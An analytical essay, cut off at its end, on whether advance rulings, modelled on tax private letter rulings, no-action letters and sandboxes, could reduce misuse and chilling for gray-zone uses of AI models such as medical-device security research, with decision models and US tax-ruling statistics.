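# Advance rulings for gray-zone uses of powerful AI models and their precedent effects

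## What an advance ruling is and which AI uses are ambiguous

An advance ruling is an official answer, given before a person acts, about whether the act is allowed. Companies ask tax authorities for one before a merger, and investment firms ask securities regulators before they launch an unusual product. In 2025 and 2026, companies that sell access to powerful AI models opened similar programs, in which they vet applicants and relax a model's safeguards for the people they approve. It is an open question whether more rulings of this sort would reduce misuse, and whether they would stop legitimate researchers from abandoning work they fear the rules forbid.

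Rulings matter most for gray-zone uses of a model, which are uses that the rules neither clearly allow nor clearly forbid, or whose permissibility depends on facts that the ruling body (an agency, company or committee) cannot see. For example, an independent researcher who suspects a flaw in a medical device may want a model's help to confirm that the flaw is exploitable. If it is, the manufacturer needs to know, and a confirmed flaw is harder to dismiss than a suspected one. But an attacker would want the same confirmation. It is also unclear who must give the researcher permission: the manufacturer, the hospital that runs the device, or the patient who depends on it.

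### The forms a ruling takes

In tax law, an advance ruling is a statement that a tax administration issues, at a taxpayer's request, on the tax consequences of future transactions, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff note *Should Taxpayers Be Able to Obtain Binding Advance Rulings?* (2004). In most countries the ruling binds the administration, but only for the transaction as the taxpayer described it, and only while the law stays the same. The taxpayer is usually free to ignore it.

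The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and swaps, also insists on real plans and full facts. Under its rule *Requests for exemptive, no-action and interpretative letters*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, staff do not answer hypothetical questions or requests on behalf of an unnamed person, and they answer questions about completed acts only in extraordinary circumstances. Someone who knows the facts must certify that they are true and complete. The requester cannot treat a lack of reply as approval.

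Advance rulings differ in what they give the requester. In a no-action letter, agency staff state that they will not recommend enforcement against the act described. A CFTC letter binds only the division that signed it, so the commission itself could still bring a case. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also issues no-action letters. In a private letter ruling, a tax authority answers one taxpayer about one transaction. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) updates the terms for these rulings every year, most recently in its *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025).

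An advisory opinion is an agency's formal answer to a legal question about a specific planned act, and the law determines what effect the answer has. The U.S. Code's *Advisory opinions* section on elections gives the Federal Election Commission 60 days to issue one, or 20 if a candidate asks shortly before an election. The inspector general of the U.S. health department also issues them, but on narrower terms, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Affected parties* rule bars anyone who did not join in the request from relying on the answer.

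A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which selected firms test a product under relaxed or clarified rules. The EU AI Act's *AI regulatory sandboxes* article obliges member states to have at least one running at national level by August 2, 2027. A July 2026 amendment to the Act allows the EU's AI Office to run another for the whole Union. In an access program, a provider (a company that offers access to an AI model and sets the terms of its use) vets applicants and relaxes the model's safeguards for those it approves. One example is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for people who do security work.

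| Instrument | Who answers | What the answer promises | Whom it protects | Can the ruling body withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-action letter | Staff of the SEC or the CFTC | Staff will not recommend enforcement | The beneficiary; at the SEC, sometimes others in substantially similar circumstances | Yes; SEC staff reserve the right to change position |
| Private letter ruling | Lawyers at the IRS | A stated tax treatment for the transaction described | The taxpayer who asked, and in part its shareholders | Yes, but generally only for the future if the facts were complete and the taxpayer relied in good faith |
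| Advisory opinion | The Federal Election Commission, or the health inspector general | In elections, no sanction for good-faith reliance | In elections, also anyone whose act is materially the same; in health, requesters only | In health, yes; retroactively only if the requester did not fully disclose the facts |
| Sandbox admission | A national authority under the EU AI Act | No administrative fines if the firm follows the plan and the guidance in good faith | The participating firm | Yes, if no effective mitigation of a significant risk is possible |
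| Access program | Anthropic | Fewer interruptions from the model's safeguards | The approved person or organization | Yes, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies |

The harm from withdrawing a ruling depends on whether the withdrawal is retroactive. Under *Rescission, termination or modification* (1998), in the Code of Federal Regulations, the health inspector general may rescind an opinion, making it void from the day of issue, only if the requester failed to disclose the material facts fully and accurately. Termination and modification apply only from then on, and a requester who promptly stops or adjusts in good faith faces no proceedings. The IRS also avoided retroactive effect when it revoked a 2019 ruling on investment tax credits in May 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Issues PLR Revoking Investment Tax Credit Ruling on Accounting Method Changes* (2026) reported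 that it did so to protect the taxpayer who had relied on the ruling.

Access programs only partly belong in this family. With most of the other instruments, an enforcer promises to hold back or tells the requester how it will apply the law. Approval by Anthropic changes what the model will do, but the company's usage policy (its rules on what people may use its models for) still applies in full. The approval therefore lets a person do a general kind of work with fewer blocks, but it doesn't settle whether a particular test on a particular device is permissible, which is what the researcher with the medical device wants to know.

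None of these instruments is a license in the strict sense. Acting without a required license is itself a violation, but someone who never asks for an advance ruling may still go ahead at their own risk. An access program blurs this distinction, because the model may refuse to help an unapproved user. OpenAI has tried both designs. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), in October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval of their applications, and two weeks later it replaced registration with monitoring for violations. It still requires prior approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses.

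Under a safe harbor, an authority promises not to punish anyone who meets published conditions, so nobody has to ask first. This takes fewer resources than answering people one by one, but researchers have to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and a researcher in the gray zone may be unable to tell.

### Precedent, formal and informal

A ruling addressed to one person can come to apply to many others. Formal precedent is an earlier ruling that the law lets others rely on, or requires the ruling body to follow. In US election law, for example, the U.S. Code lets anyone rely on an advisory opinion if their own activity is "indistinguishable in all its material aspects" from the one in the opinion. If a ruling on the medical device had that effect, a second researcher planning the same test in the same circumstances could proceed without asking for a new ruling.

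Informal precedent is an earlier ruling that others treat as a rule although it legally binds nobody beyond its requester. The CFTC's procedure tends to encourage it. Only the beneficiary may rely on a no-action letter, but the Code of Federal Regulations requires each new requester to identify earlier public letters on similar facts, including unfavorable ones, and the conditions that staff attached to them. A lawyer preparing a request therefore has good reason to treat those conditions as what staff currently require for approval. The IRS does more to prevent informal precedent. Its staff may not use or cite a ruling as precedent unless the agency has published it in the *Internal Revenue Bulletin*, where ordinary private letter rulings do not appear.

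Others can learn from a published ruling even where they cannot rely on it. The IMF staff note recommends publication partly because it shows other taxpayers that the administration is willing to rule on such a question, and partly because outsiders can then spot a ruling with no basis in law. The note also reports that some countries are reluctant to allow private rulings because taxation would then depend on the administration's decisions and not on the law. This objection seems to me stronger when rulings accumulate into unofficial rules, since the people bound by them in practice had no part in the original request.

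### Two layers of rules on AI use

The researcher with the medical device must follow both the provider's usage policy and public law. The provider can withdraw access if the researcher breaks its policy. Anthropic, for example, can warn users, limit their access or close their accounts. It reported in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, for violations of all kinds. Under public law, authorities can impose fines or prosecute, and people who suffer damage can sue.

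Clearance from a provider does not bind the government, or vice versa, because neither controls the other's sanctions. A provider cannot promise that a user won't be prosecuted, and providers are careful not to suggest it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows authorized security research only "provided the activity complies with applicable law", and OpenAI describes its rules as "no substitute for legal requirements". A provider can also refuse a legal use. OpenAI, for instance, bars the use of its services for real money gambling, with no exception for places where gambling is lawful. A provider might well accept an agency's letter as evidence that a project is respectable, and a court might take a provider's approval as a sign of good faith, but neither has to.

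Different authorities enforce different public laws. Under the EU AI Act, a sandbox participant is protected from fines under other laws only if the authorities responsible for those laws actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance. The participant also remains liable for damage to third parties. A researcher could therefore have a provider's approval and a favorable letter from a device regulator and still face a claim from the manufacturer.

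### Where the ambiguity comes from

Anthropic forbids users from discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner". It exempts work on systems the user owns or operates, work the owner has authorized, and work done under a bug bounty program (a company's offer to pay for reports of flaws) or a vulnerability disclosure policy (a company's published terms for receiving such reports). It also lists medical devices as critical infrastructure that users may not help disrupt. These rules are fairly detailed, but it is still hard to tell whether they allow the researcher's request.

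The rule's vagueness is part of the trouble. It is unclear who the "system owner" is when a manufacturer wrote a device's software, a hospital runs the device and a patient wears it. If the researcher bought a second-hand unit, the "system" could be that unit alone or the whole product line, including the units now attached to patients. OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" is similarly unclear. OpenAI doesn't define the phrase, which could cover tests of only its own models or tests of anybody's product.

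A ruling resolves this kind of vagueness because the body that wrote the rule can decide what it means without needing any hidden facts. For example, Anthropic could rule that the buyer's own consent is enough for a unit that the buyer owns and keeps away from patients and hospital networks. That answer would be just as useful to the next researcher, so publishing the ruling could do much more good than keeping it private.

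A use can also be ambiguous because the request doesn't reveal its purpose. Security work is dual-use, meaning it can serve legitimate or harmful ends, and a researcher's request may read exactly like an attacker's. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page that many practitioners do legitimate work that overlaps with the dual-use category its safeguards affect. A ruling body can ask about purpose, check the requester's identity and review their past work, but it ultimately rules on the purpose the requester states.

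Tax authorities manage the same weakness by making the ruling conditional. An IRS examiner who later reviews the taxpayer's return must check whether the taxpayer's statements were accurate and whether the transaction went ahead substantially as proposed. If the taxpayer misstated or left out controlling facts, the IRS revokes the ruling retroactively. This deters lying, provided that somebody checks, but I doubt that it would work as well for the medical device. The IRS can collect unpaid tax years later, but revoking an approval after someone has used the flaw against a patient doesn't undo the harm. Conditional rulings therefore protect far less when the harm is physical and quick.

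The remaining difficulty is proving authorization. Even if the rule is clear, the hospital's consent is what counts, and the researcher's motives are good, the provider still cannot tell whether the hospital has agreed. A ruling can help by specifying what counts as proof, such as a signed letter or a disclosure policy that names the device, and the stricter tiers of an access program may require similar evidence. But a ruling cannot replace missing consent. If the manufacturer and the hospital both ignore the researcher's messages, the provider can waive only its own requirement. Independent researchers probably face this problem more often than security firms, whose clients sign a contract before the work starts.

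The medical-device case involves all of this at once. It makes sense to settle the meaning of the rule first, because nobody can tell which signature is missing until someone decides who the system owner is.

### What rulings should change

Whether advance rulings are worth having depends on how they affect misuse and chilling. Misuse is harmful acts that people carry out with a model's help, and chilling is people abandoning legitimate work because they can't tell whether it is allowed. Chilling differs from blocking because the researcher never sends the request, perhaps for fear of losing their account, so the provider has no record of the abandoned work. A researcher stopped by a filter at least knows what happened, and Anthropic notes that triggering one of its real-time safeguards does not by itself indicate a violation.

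A ruling body can err by approving a harmful use (a false approval) or refusing a legitimate one (a false denial). Reducing one kind of error often increases the other, but error rates are only loosely related to how much misuse the body prevents or how much it reduces the chilling of legitimate research. A body that refuses everybody makes no false approvals, but it may prevent very little misuse if attackers turn to another model or never apply at all. Approving every honest applicant does little about chilling if most honest researchers never apply. The number of rulings issued therefore measures neither outcome. For the medical device, useful evidence would show whether the researcher confirmed and reported a flaw that would otherwise have stayed in the device, and whether an impostor with the same story would have got the same help.

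## Who asks for a ruling, who stays silent and who lies

Someone with a gray-zone project can ask for a ruling, go ahead without one, or give the project up. A ruling body hears only from people who ask, so its effect on preventing misuse and deterring legitimate work depends on who they are. *Legal Advice about Contemplated Acts* (Shavell, 1988) examines a closely related choice, whether to get legal advice before acting.

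### When asking pays

Let V be the project's value to the person who would carry it out, and let p be the probability that the authority would judge it forbidden. If the person goes ahead without asking, the authority detects the project with probability d. If it detects a forbidden project, it imposes a sanction, and the person loses S. Going ahead without asking is therefore worth V − dpS on average.

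Asking for a ruling involves fees, paperwork and waiting, which together reduce the requester's payoff by c. With probability p the answer is no, and the requester drops the project. Otherwise the requester carries it out under the ruling's protection and gains V. Asking is therefore worth (1 − p)V − c, while giving up the project without asking is worth 0.

Asking beats silence when (1 − p)V − c is greater than V − dpS. Subtracting V from both sides and rearranging gives

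p(dS − V) > c.

The term in brackets is what a "no" saves the requester. Someone who carries out a forbidden project expects to lose dS but still gains V, so a warning helps only if dS is larger than V. The warning is also useless if the project was lawful, so the saving counts only with probability p.

Suppose V = 100, p = 0.2, S = 1,000 and c = 10. These numbers and those in all later worked examples are illustrative.

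| Chance of detection (d) | Value of silence | Value of asking | Better choice | Without a ruling body, the person would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98 | 70 | Stay silent | Go ahead |
| 0.15 | 70 | 70 | Either | Go ahead |
| 0.30 | 40 | 70 | Ask | Go ahead |
| 0.90 | −80 | 70 | Ask | Give up |

At d = 0.9 the person would abandon a project that had an 80% chance of being lawful. A favorable ruling would prevent this chilling effect. At d = 0.3 the person would go ahead without a ruling, so a ruling would only stop the one project in five that the authority would forbid.

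At d = 0.01, a forbidden project has an expected sanction of only 10 and a value of 100, so the person wouldn't ask for a ruling even if there were no fee and no form to fill in.

V is the private value of the project, which may be tiny for an independent researcher. If the researcher who suspects a flaw in a medical device would gain only 10 from confirming it, asking is worth −2, and at d = 0.9 silence is worth −170. The researcher therefore gives up the project, even if the discovery would have protected many patients. Cutting the cost of asking from 10 to 2 would make it worthwhile for this researcher to ask.

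The algebra also holds only if people obey a refusal. At d = 0.01 that is doubtful, since going ahead after a "no" would still be worth 90. To deter them, a refusal has to raise the chance of detection, and it often does, because the authority now knows who the applicant is and what they plan to do. Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, notes that when a US taxpayer withdraws a request, the IRS passes its tentative view to the officials who would examine the return. A provider can likewise watch the account of someone it has turned down, but it can't watch what that person does with a different model.

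### Hosted models, private models and the people who never ask

Providers run their strongest models on their own servers and can log what users send, so d can be high. It isn't automatically high, because a person or filter still has to pick out the suspicious request from an enormous number of ordinary ones. But a researcher who has heard that Anthropic banned more than a million accounts in half a year may well assume that d is high, and chilling depends on what researchers assume.

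If the researcher instead downloads a model and runs it privately, no provider sees the prompts. The chance of detection is then close to zero, so the researcher has little reason to ask for a ruling. The chance is higher if the work touches other people's systems, because a hospital may notice an intrusion whichever model helped with it. Most requests will therefore probably concern hosted models or work that others could detect, and very few will concern work that someone can do alone on their own equipment.

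The size of the sanction matters as much as the chance of detection. If a person loses 100 or less when a provider closes their account, dS can never exceed V in the example, so they have no reason to ask even if detection is certain. This is true of anyone who can easily open another account, but a security firm whose staff use the model every day would lose more.

Access programs give users another reason to ask, because the model may refuse to help an unapproved user. Suppose the safeguards stop nine in ten unapproved projects, and a blocked user loses nothing but the project. At d = 0.01, the value of silence then falls from 98 to 9.8, well below the 70 from asking. Blocking can bring users into an access program even if nobody fears punishment, but only while no privately run model can do the same work.

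From 1962, European competition law relied on companies to come forward. Those that wanted an exemption from the ban on restrictive agreements had to notify the European Commission. The law firm WilmerHale (2002) wrote that the large number of notifications burdened the Commission but did little to help it detect serious infringements. The European Commission's *White Paper on modernisation of the rules implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999) had already concluded that it was "no longer possible to maintain" the centralized system, and the EU abolished it in 2004.

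The decision model predicts this pattern. The members of a secret price-fixing cartel know that p is close to 1, so asking could only cost them money, and they do better to hope that d is low. The companies that came forward mostly had agreements they could defend. The comparison isn't exact, because companies needed the Commission's decision to get an exemption, so notification was closer to a license than most advance rulings are. Still, it suggests that we shouldn't judge a ruling body by how few bad projects turn up among its requests.

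WilmerHale also reported that companies sometimes notified only to suspend or delay investigations by national authorities. A user under investigation by a provider could request a ruling for the same reason. The provider can prevent this by giving pending requests no protective effect, much as the CFTC does not let requesters treat its silence as approval.

### Requesters who lie

A malicious requester can also describe the project as legitimate and hope for approval. Suppose a ruling body receives 10,000 requests, of which 0.5% are malicious, and it approves 10% of the malicious requests and refuses 5% of the legitimate ones. It would then approve 5 of the 50 malicious requests and refuse about 498 of the 9,950 legitimate ones. These error rates are also illustrative and do not come from the denials and revocations in Anthropic's or OpenAI's cybersecurity programs.

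Screening reduces the share of malicious requesters from one in 200 to about one in 1,900 among those approved. But the refused group contains 45 malicious requesters and 498 honest ones, so about eleven in twelve refusals go to honest people. A provider that treated refusal as a sign of bad intent and closed those accounts would mostly be punishing researchers. Once people heard about the closures, asking would also seem riskier to every honest person still deciding whether to do it.

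Suppose the body becomes stricter, which halves false approvals to 5% but doubles false denials to 10%. On average, it then stops 2.5 more malicious requests and refuses about 498 more legitimate ones, or roughly 199 for each additional malicious request it stops. That is a good trade if one malicious approval might lead to an epidemic, but probably a bad one if it leads to a defaced website, so a single error rate for all gray-zone uses makes little sense.

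Whether a 10% chance of approval tempts someone to lie depends on how much the project is worth to them. If a harmful project is worth 100 and the fee for a ruling is 10, lying gains nothing on average, before counting the risk that someone later discovers the lie. If the project is worth 10,000, as a successful extortion scheme might be, lying gains 990 on average. A higher fee would deter liars with less to gain, but it would also drive off a researcher whose private gain is only 10. Fees screen out the people who stand to gain least, which is close to the opposite of what a ruling body wants.

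The body issuing rulings does better to ask for evidence that is easy for an honest requester to provide and hard to fake, such as a letter from the hospital that owns the device. Identity checks also make lying harder. Without them, a liar could apply ten times under ten names and, with an independent 10% chance each time, would have about a 65% chance of at least one approval.

The body that issues rulings must also decide how much to explain. *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1992) uses a standard model of accidents to examine whether people seek more legal advice than is good for society. It finds that demand is excessive whenever the advice identifies errors that the legal system will make. Detailed reasons for a refusal can also reveal such errors, because a liar can use them to work out which story to try next. Honest researchers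 need those reasons too, to find out whether a smaller test or one more signature would change the answer. One compromise is to explain fully how the body interprets its rules and say much less about how it checks the facts.

### How people behave while the rule stays vague

Most people will never get a ruling, and many of them can scale a project down instead of dropping it. For example, a security tester can stop at showing that a flaw exists instead of taking control of the device. Calfee and Craswell (1985) modeled this kind of choice in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*.

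In one of their examples, a railroad chooses x, the risk that its sparks will set fire to neighboring fields. A risk of x brings the railroad a benefit B(x) and costs its neighbors L(x). The best level for society, x*, is where a little more risk would add as much to the cost as to the benefit. A court will set a limit on risk and make the railroad pay for all the damage if x is over it, but the railroad has to choose x before it knows the limit. F(x) is the chance that x turns out to be over the limit.

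Writing L′ and F′ for the rates at which L and F rise with x, the effect on the railroad's expected profit of taking slightly more risk than x* is

(1 − F(x*))L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*).

The term before the minus sign is the railroad's incentive to take too much risk, since with probability 1 − F(x*) the court finds no violation and the neighbors bear the extra damage. The term after it is an incentive for caution, since holding back a little improves the railroad's chance of paying nothing. Either term can be larger, so a vague rule can make people reckless or excessively cautious, even if the court is equally likely to err in either direction. Calfee and Craswell also show that people who dislike risk lean further toward caution.

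The excessive caution comes from the sudden jump in the penalty at the limit. If the railroad had to pay only for the damage beyond what the standard allowed, a tiny overstep would cost almost nothing and the railroad would have no reason to be overcautious. An account ban is an extreme case of such a jump, because a researcher who oversteps slightly can lose as much as one who oversteps wildly. A provider could therefore reduce some of the excessive caution by answering small oversteps with a warning or a temporary restriction, without issuing any rulings. But people near the limit would then have less reason to hold back.

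Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, argues for multiplying penalties to offset uncertain detection but not uncertain law, which seems sensible for gray-zone uses of AI. A heavy penalty for concealing an attack is easy to defend, but the same penalty for misreading "system owner" would mostly frighten careful people. The usual advice is to set the penalty at ten times the harm if authorities catch one offender in ten. Calfee and Craswell found that under vague standards this is right only in special cases, and that the best multiplier may even be below one. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, identified further enforcement regimes in which the advice generally fails.

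Raskolnikov's more basic objection to the earlier work is that words like "overcautious" mean something only if someone knows the ideal level of the activity, and for most regulation nobody does. Nobody knows how much probing of pacemakers is ideal, either. He therefore asks instead how likely the chosen conduct is to be lawful, and reruns the earlier simulations to find out.

In one of Raskolnikov's scenarios, an actor facing an almost perfectly clear rule chose conduct that was certain to be lawful. As the rule became vaguer, the actor grew more cautious, but the chance that the conduct was lawful still fell to 82%. With even more vagueness, the actor grew less cautious, and the chance fell to 50% and then 45%. Vaguer rules lowered the chance of compliance in all 40 symmetric scenarios, although in nine of them the relationship reversed at unrealistically high levels of uncertainty.

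These simulations suggest that regulators who keep rules vague on purpose are usually wrong to believe that people who can't see the line will stay well away from it. People may keep further back, but not far enough to make up for the greater uncertainty. However, the simulations assume that the authority sees everything, so they fit hosted models much better than private ones.

The people subject to the rule tend to gain from clarity too. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* explains why large companies will accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear. Greater uncertainty makes a given effort to comply more likely to fall short, which is expensive, and more likely to exceed the requirement by a wide margin, which earns the company nothing. By the same reasoning, a researcher might prefer permission to test one unplugged device over a broad assurance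 about "responsible" research.

Vague rules also drift if the authority says nothing. Raskolnikov describes this drift among tax lawyers, partly from experience in practice. A law requires a company to transfer "substantially all" of its assets, and lawyers advise that 80% should be enough. After some deals go through unchallenged, the lawyers begin to treat 80% as safe and to approve lower figures with the confidence they first had in 80%. The law hasn't changed, but clients take weaker and weaker positions. Users of AI models could easily do the same with a usage policy by trading stories about what got through. The authority can stop the drift by clarifying the rule, for example with a public ruling, or by announcing that the question is still open.

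The choice between issuing individual rulings and publishing a general rule depends partly on how often the question comes up. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, whose content the authority settles before people act, from standards, whose content it settles afterward. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to use because each person has to figure out what they require and each adjudicator has to do so again. An advance ruling also settles the content early, but only for one case at a time, which suits an unusual project that nobody will repeat. If 500 researchers want to know whether they may test second-hand devices, publishing one rule takes far less work than issuing 500 rulings.

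### Why expected copying makes approval less likely

In the decision model, a project has the same chance of refusal whether the authority reviews it before or after the act. Givati argues that a tax authority is stricter beforehand. Other taxpayers don't hear about it when an auditor accepts a generous reading of the law, but they can read the released text of an IRS ruling that accepts the same reading, and the agency has a duty to treat similar taxpayers alike. If the reading would reduce future revenue, approving it in advance therefore costs the agency more. By statute, such rulings can't be used as precedent, but lawyers and courts often cite them anyway.

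The argument applies well beyond tax. Suppose a ruling body values a legitimate project at 100 and puts the harm of a malicious one at 50,000. A requester who passed the screening described above has about one chance in 1,900 of being malicious, so the approval is worth about 73. People who copy the approval never went through the screening. If one in 200 of them is malicious, each copier who would otherwise have held back does about 150 in net harm on average. A single expected copier is then enough to make the approval harmful overall, so the body refuses an honest requester because of what other people might do.

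Copying isn't always a reason to refuse a request, though. When a ruling only settles what a term means, as it might for buyers of second-hand devices, each copy adds to the benefit. Ruling bodies are reluctant when an approval rests on facts about the requester, such as a clean record, that copiers may lack. A body that takes the blame for every misuse and gets little credit for the research it allows will also dislike copies, even when they do good on balance.

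Access programs are partly protected from precedent effects because each approval leaves the safeguards in place for everyone else. They still face pressure from the next applicant, who asks why a similar firm was admitted.

Givati adds a reason why a taxpayer may get a better answer by acting first than by asking for a ruling. Suppose a deal will earn $100,000 before tax, and the tax is either $20,000 or $80,000. There is an 80% chance that a court would choose the higher figure. The taxpayer could do another deal worth $40,000 instead. After an adverse ruling, the taxpayer switches to the other deal, because going ahead and appealing is worth only $32,000. But a taxpayer who has already done the first deal will appeal, because $32,000 is better than the $20,000 left after paying the higher tax. If the authority fears that a court would use this case to set a generous precedent, it can safely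 refuse the lower tax before the deal but may have to accept it afterward to avoid an appeal.

This should matter less for AI providers, which can close an account without going to court. But they face a different pressure. Givati also argues that a taxpayer who asks for a ruling is implicitly threatening to do something else, which may bring in less tax, if the answer is no. Similarly, a researcher whose request is refused can turn to a privately run model, and the provider then loses the customer and can no longer see the work. This gives the provider a reason to approve some borderline requests.

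Where the reluctance is the stronger effect, it changes who asks. If expected copying doubles the chance of refusal from 0.2 to 0.4, while the chance that the authority would forbid the project afterward stays at 0.2, asking is worth 50 instead of 70. Staying silent is then the better choice whenever the chance of detection is below 0.25, rather than below 0.15. The people most likely to stay silent are those whose questions many others share, although public answers to those questions would have helped the most.

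## Private tax rulings in the United States and Luxembourg

The IRS announced its program of private letter rulings in 1953 and kept most of the rulings secret until the 1970s, as Lederman recounts in *Avoiding Scandals Through Tax Rulings Transparency*. It now publishes redacted copies. Luxembourg kept its rulings confidential, but in 2014 journalists released hundreds of them. The American figures help explain why so few people ask for rulings, and the Luxembourg documents are a rare record of a ruling body whose country profited from approving requests.

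### How a US taxpayer gets a ruling

A request for an IRS ruling must name the taxpayer, state all the relevant facts and include the contracts for the planned transaction. It also lists the details that the taxpayer wants the IRS to delete from the public copy. The taxpayer signs the request under penalty of perjury and pays the fee in advance. The accounting firm RSM puts the standard fee for 2026 at $43,700, the same as in 2025, with reduced fees of $3,450 and $9,775 for certain small organizations.

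Once the request reaches the right branch, IRS staff have 21 days to contact the taxpayer. If they can already tell, they say whether they will recommend the ruling the taxpayer wants and whether a minor change to the transaction would help. Nothing they say at this stage binds the IRS. If they need more facts, the taxpayer has another 21 days to supply them. If the taxpayer misses that deadline, the IRS closes the request and charges a new fee to reopen it.

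The taxpayer has a right to one conference with the staff, who later explain their conclusion. If it is unfavorable, the taxpayer has ten days to withdraw the request, and otherwise receives a written adverse ruling.

Staff generally tell the examiners about a withdrawn request, but usually not if the taxpayer states in writing that it has abandoned the transaction. Withdrawing a request about a doubtful plan therefore brings little extra risk of scrutiny unless the taxpayer goes ahead with the plan anyway.

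If the IRS issues a ruling, examiners get a copy whether it is favorable or not. The taxpayer attaches the ruling to the tax return and can rely on it if the transaction went ahead substantially as described. The IRS publishes a redacted version about three months after issuing the ruling.

Getting a ruling often takes months. Lederman cites a 2010 audit in which the Treasury's inspector general for tax looked at 65 rulings. Of these, 35 took 121 to 180 days, 15 missed the IRS's 180-day target, and the slowest took almost ten years.

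### How few taxpayers ask

Givati counted 5,782 private letter rulings for 1981 and 1,436 for 2007. Lederman repeated the database search for later years and found that the count had fallen to 815 by 2019. In 2007, taxpayers filed 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 appeals within the IRS, or about 21 court cases and 55 appeals for every ruling.

Givati considers these numbers surprisingly low, given how much uncertainty the disputes reveal. Comparing rulings with disputes probably overstates the gap, because many disputes are about what happened or whether the taxpayer can prove it, which an advance ruling wouldn't have settled. Others involve sums too small to justify a formal request. A better measure of uptake would divide the number of rulings by the number of planned transactions whose tax treatment was unclear, but nobody counts those transactions.

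Between 2002 and 2006, taxpayers made about 1,652 requests for private rulings a year, leaving aside routine accounting changes. The IRS published about 1,332 rulings a year and attributed the difference of 320, nearly one request in five, to withdrawals. Taxpayers commonly withdraw when they learn that the answer will be no, so the published rulings are mostly approvals and may make the IRS look more generous than it is.

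### Why they stay silent

For most taxpayers, requesting a ruling makes IRS scrutiny certain when it would otherwise be unlikely. In 2007 the IRS audited 1.03% of individual returns and 1.24% of corporate returns, but it examines every transaction submitted for a ruling. Givati lists this increased scrutiny as one of five strategic reasons not to request one.

The largest companies can't count on escaping an audit. In 2004 the IRS audited every large company in several industries, including heavy manufacturing and retail. But auditors still overlook issues in a long return, and a request for a ruling draws their attention to the doubtful issue.

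Givati argues that even if an auditor is sure to spot the issue, the taxpayer should prefer the auditor to the national office, because the auditor is less expert. If the auditor wrongly accepts a generous reading of the law, the taxpayer gains and nobody appeals, whereas if the auditor wrongly rejects a good argument, the taxpayer can appeal. More errors of both kinds therefore help the taxpayer on balance. This assumes that appeals are cheap, which is truer for a large company than for a small one. AI users face a similar asymmetry with automated safeguards, since a user whom a filter wrongly lets through has no reason to complain.

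Givati's remaining reasons are that the IRS is stricter when it expects other taxpayers to copy a ruling, and that it may give way to a taxpayer who has already completed a deal, because that taxpayer has more reason to fight.

Taxpayers also have two reasons to ask for a ruling. Asking lets them implicitly threaten to switch to another deal that would yield less tax, and it removes the risk of a penalty. Givati thinks that risk is small for anyone whose reading of the law is arguable. The 75% penalty for fraud requires intentional wrongdoing. The 20% penalty for negligence doesn't apply to a position with a "reasonable basis", even though such a position may have well under a 50% chance of winning in court. Taxpayers who followed a lawyer's or accountant's advice in good faith often have a defense as well.

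The tax evidence may not fully apply to AI because the consequences of a good-faith mistake can differ. A taxpayer who guesses wrong in good faith usually pays the tax that was due all along, plus interest, while a researcher who guesses wrong about a usage policy might lose their account. If providers punish reasonable mistakes more harshly than the IRS does, researchers have more to gain than taxpayers from asking for a ruling.

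Taxpayers do request rulings when a mistake would be very expensive. If a company spins off a division and the transaction fails to qualify as tax-free, both the company and its shareholders owe tax, and the shareholders may sue the managers. The managers of a private foundation can owe tax personally if the foundation makes a forbidden transaction. By Givati's count, spin-offs and private foundations accounted for 123 of the rulings from 2007, or about one in twelve.

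### Are rulings just too expensive and slow?

A simpler explanation for the low numbers is that rulings cost too much and take too long. But taxpayers can have a strategic reason not to ask even when a ruling is free and instant. Suppose a generous reading of the law would save a taxpayer $100,000, the IRS has an even chance of rejecting that reading whenever it looks, and the taxpayer will do the deal whether or not the IRS accepts it. If the IRS audits 1% of such returns and adds a 20% penalty to the unpaid tax, not asking costs the taxpayer $600 on average. Asking costs $50,000 on average, because half the time the taxpayer loses the saving.

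If a company is certain to be audited and its auditors are certain to notice the issue, not requesting a ruling costs it $60,000. A free ruling would be worth having, but requesting one at the 2026 fee costs $93,700. When $10 million is at stake, the fee hardly matters. A high fee therefore mostly deters taxpayers who expect scrutiny and have modest sums at stake, while low audit rates deter almost everyone else. If no penalty applies, even a closely audited company gains nothing from asking unless the answer would change its plans.

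The history of the fee supports Givati's view that cost is only part of the explanation.

| Year | Private letter rulings | Standard fee at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 5,782 | None |
| 1987 | 3,932 | None |
| 1988 | 3,820 | $300 |
| 1990 | 3,193 | $2,500 |
| 2007 | 1,436 | $10,000 |

The number of rulings was modest even when they were free, and it fell by almost a third between 1981 and 1987, before there was any fee. The number changed little when the IRS introduced a small fee in 1988. After the sharp increase in 1990, it dropped to 2,344 within a year, which looks like an effect of price, even though the IRS offered a $500 rate to people with lower incomes. The number stayed roughly level from 1993 to 2006. Delay is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because many taxpayers learn within 21 days which way the staff are leaning.

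But the strategic reasons don't explain the decline very well either, because they also applied in 1981, when taxpayers obtained four times as many rulings as in 2007. The IRS may be partly responsible. It publishes a list of topics on which it won't rule, and it can decline a request because it lacks the staff. Ruling on fewer topics would reduce the number of rulings even if taxpayers wanted them as much as before. The steep rise in the fee since 2007 has probably also discouraged some requests. The evidence suggests that cheaper and faster rulings would attract more requests, but mainly from people who already expect the authority to find them.

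### Secret rulings and private libraries

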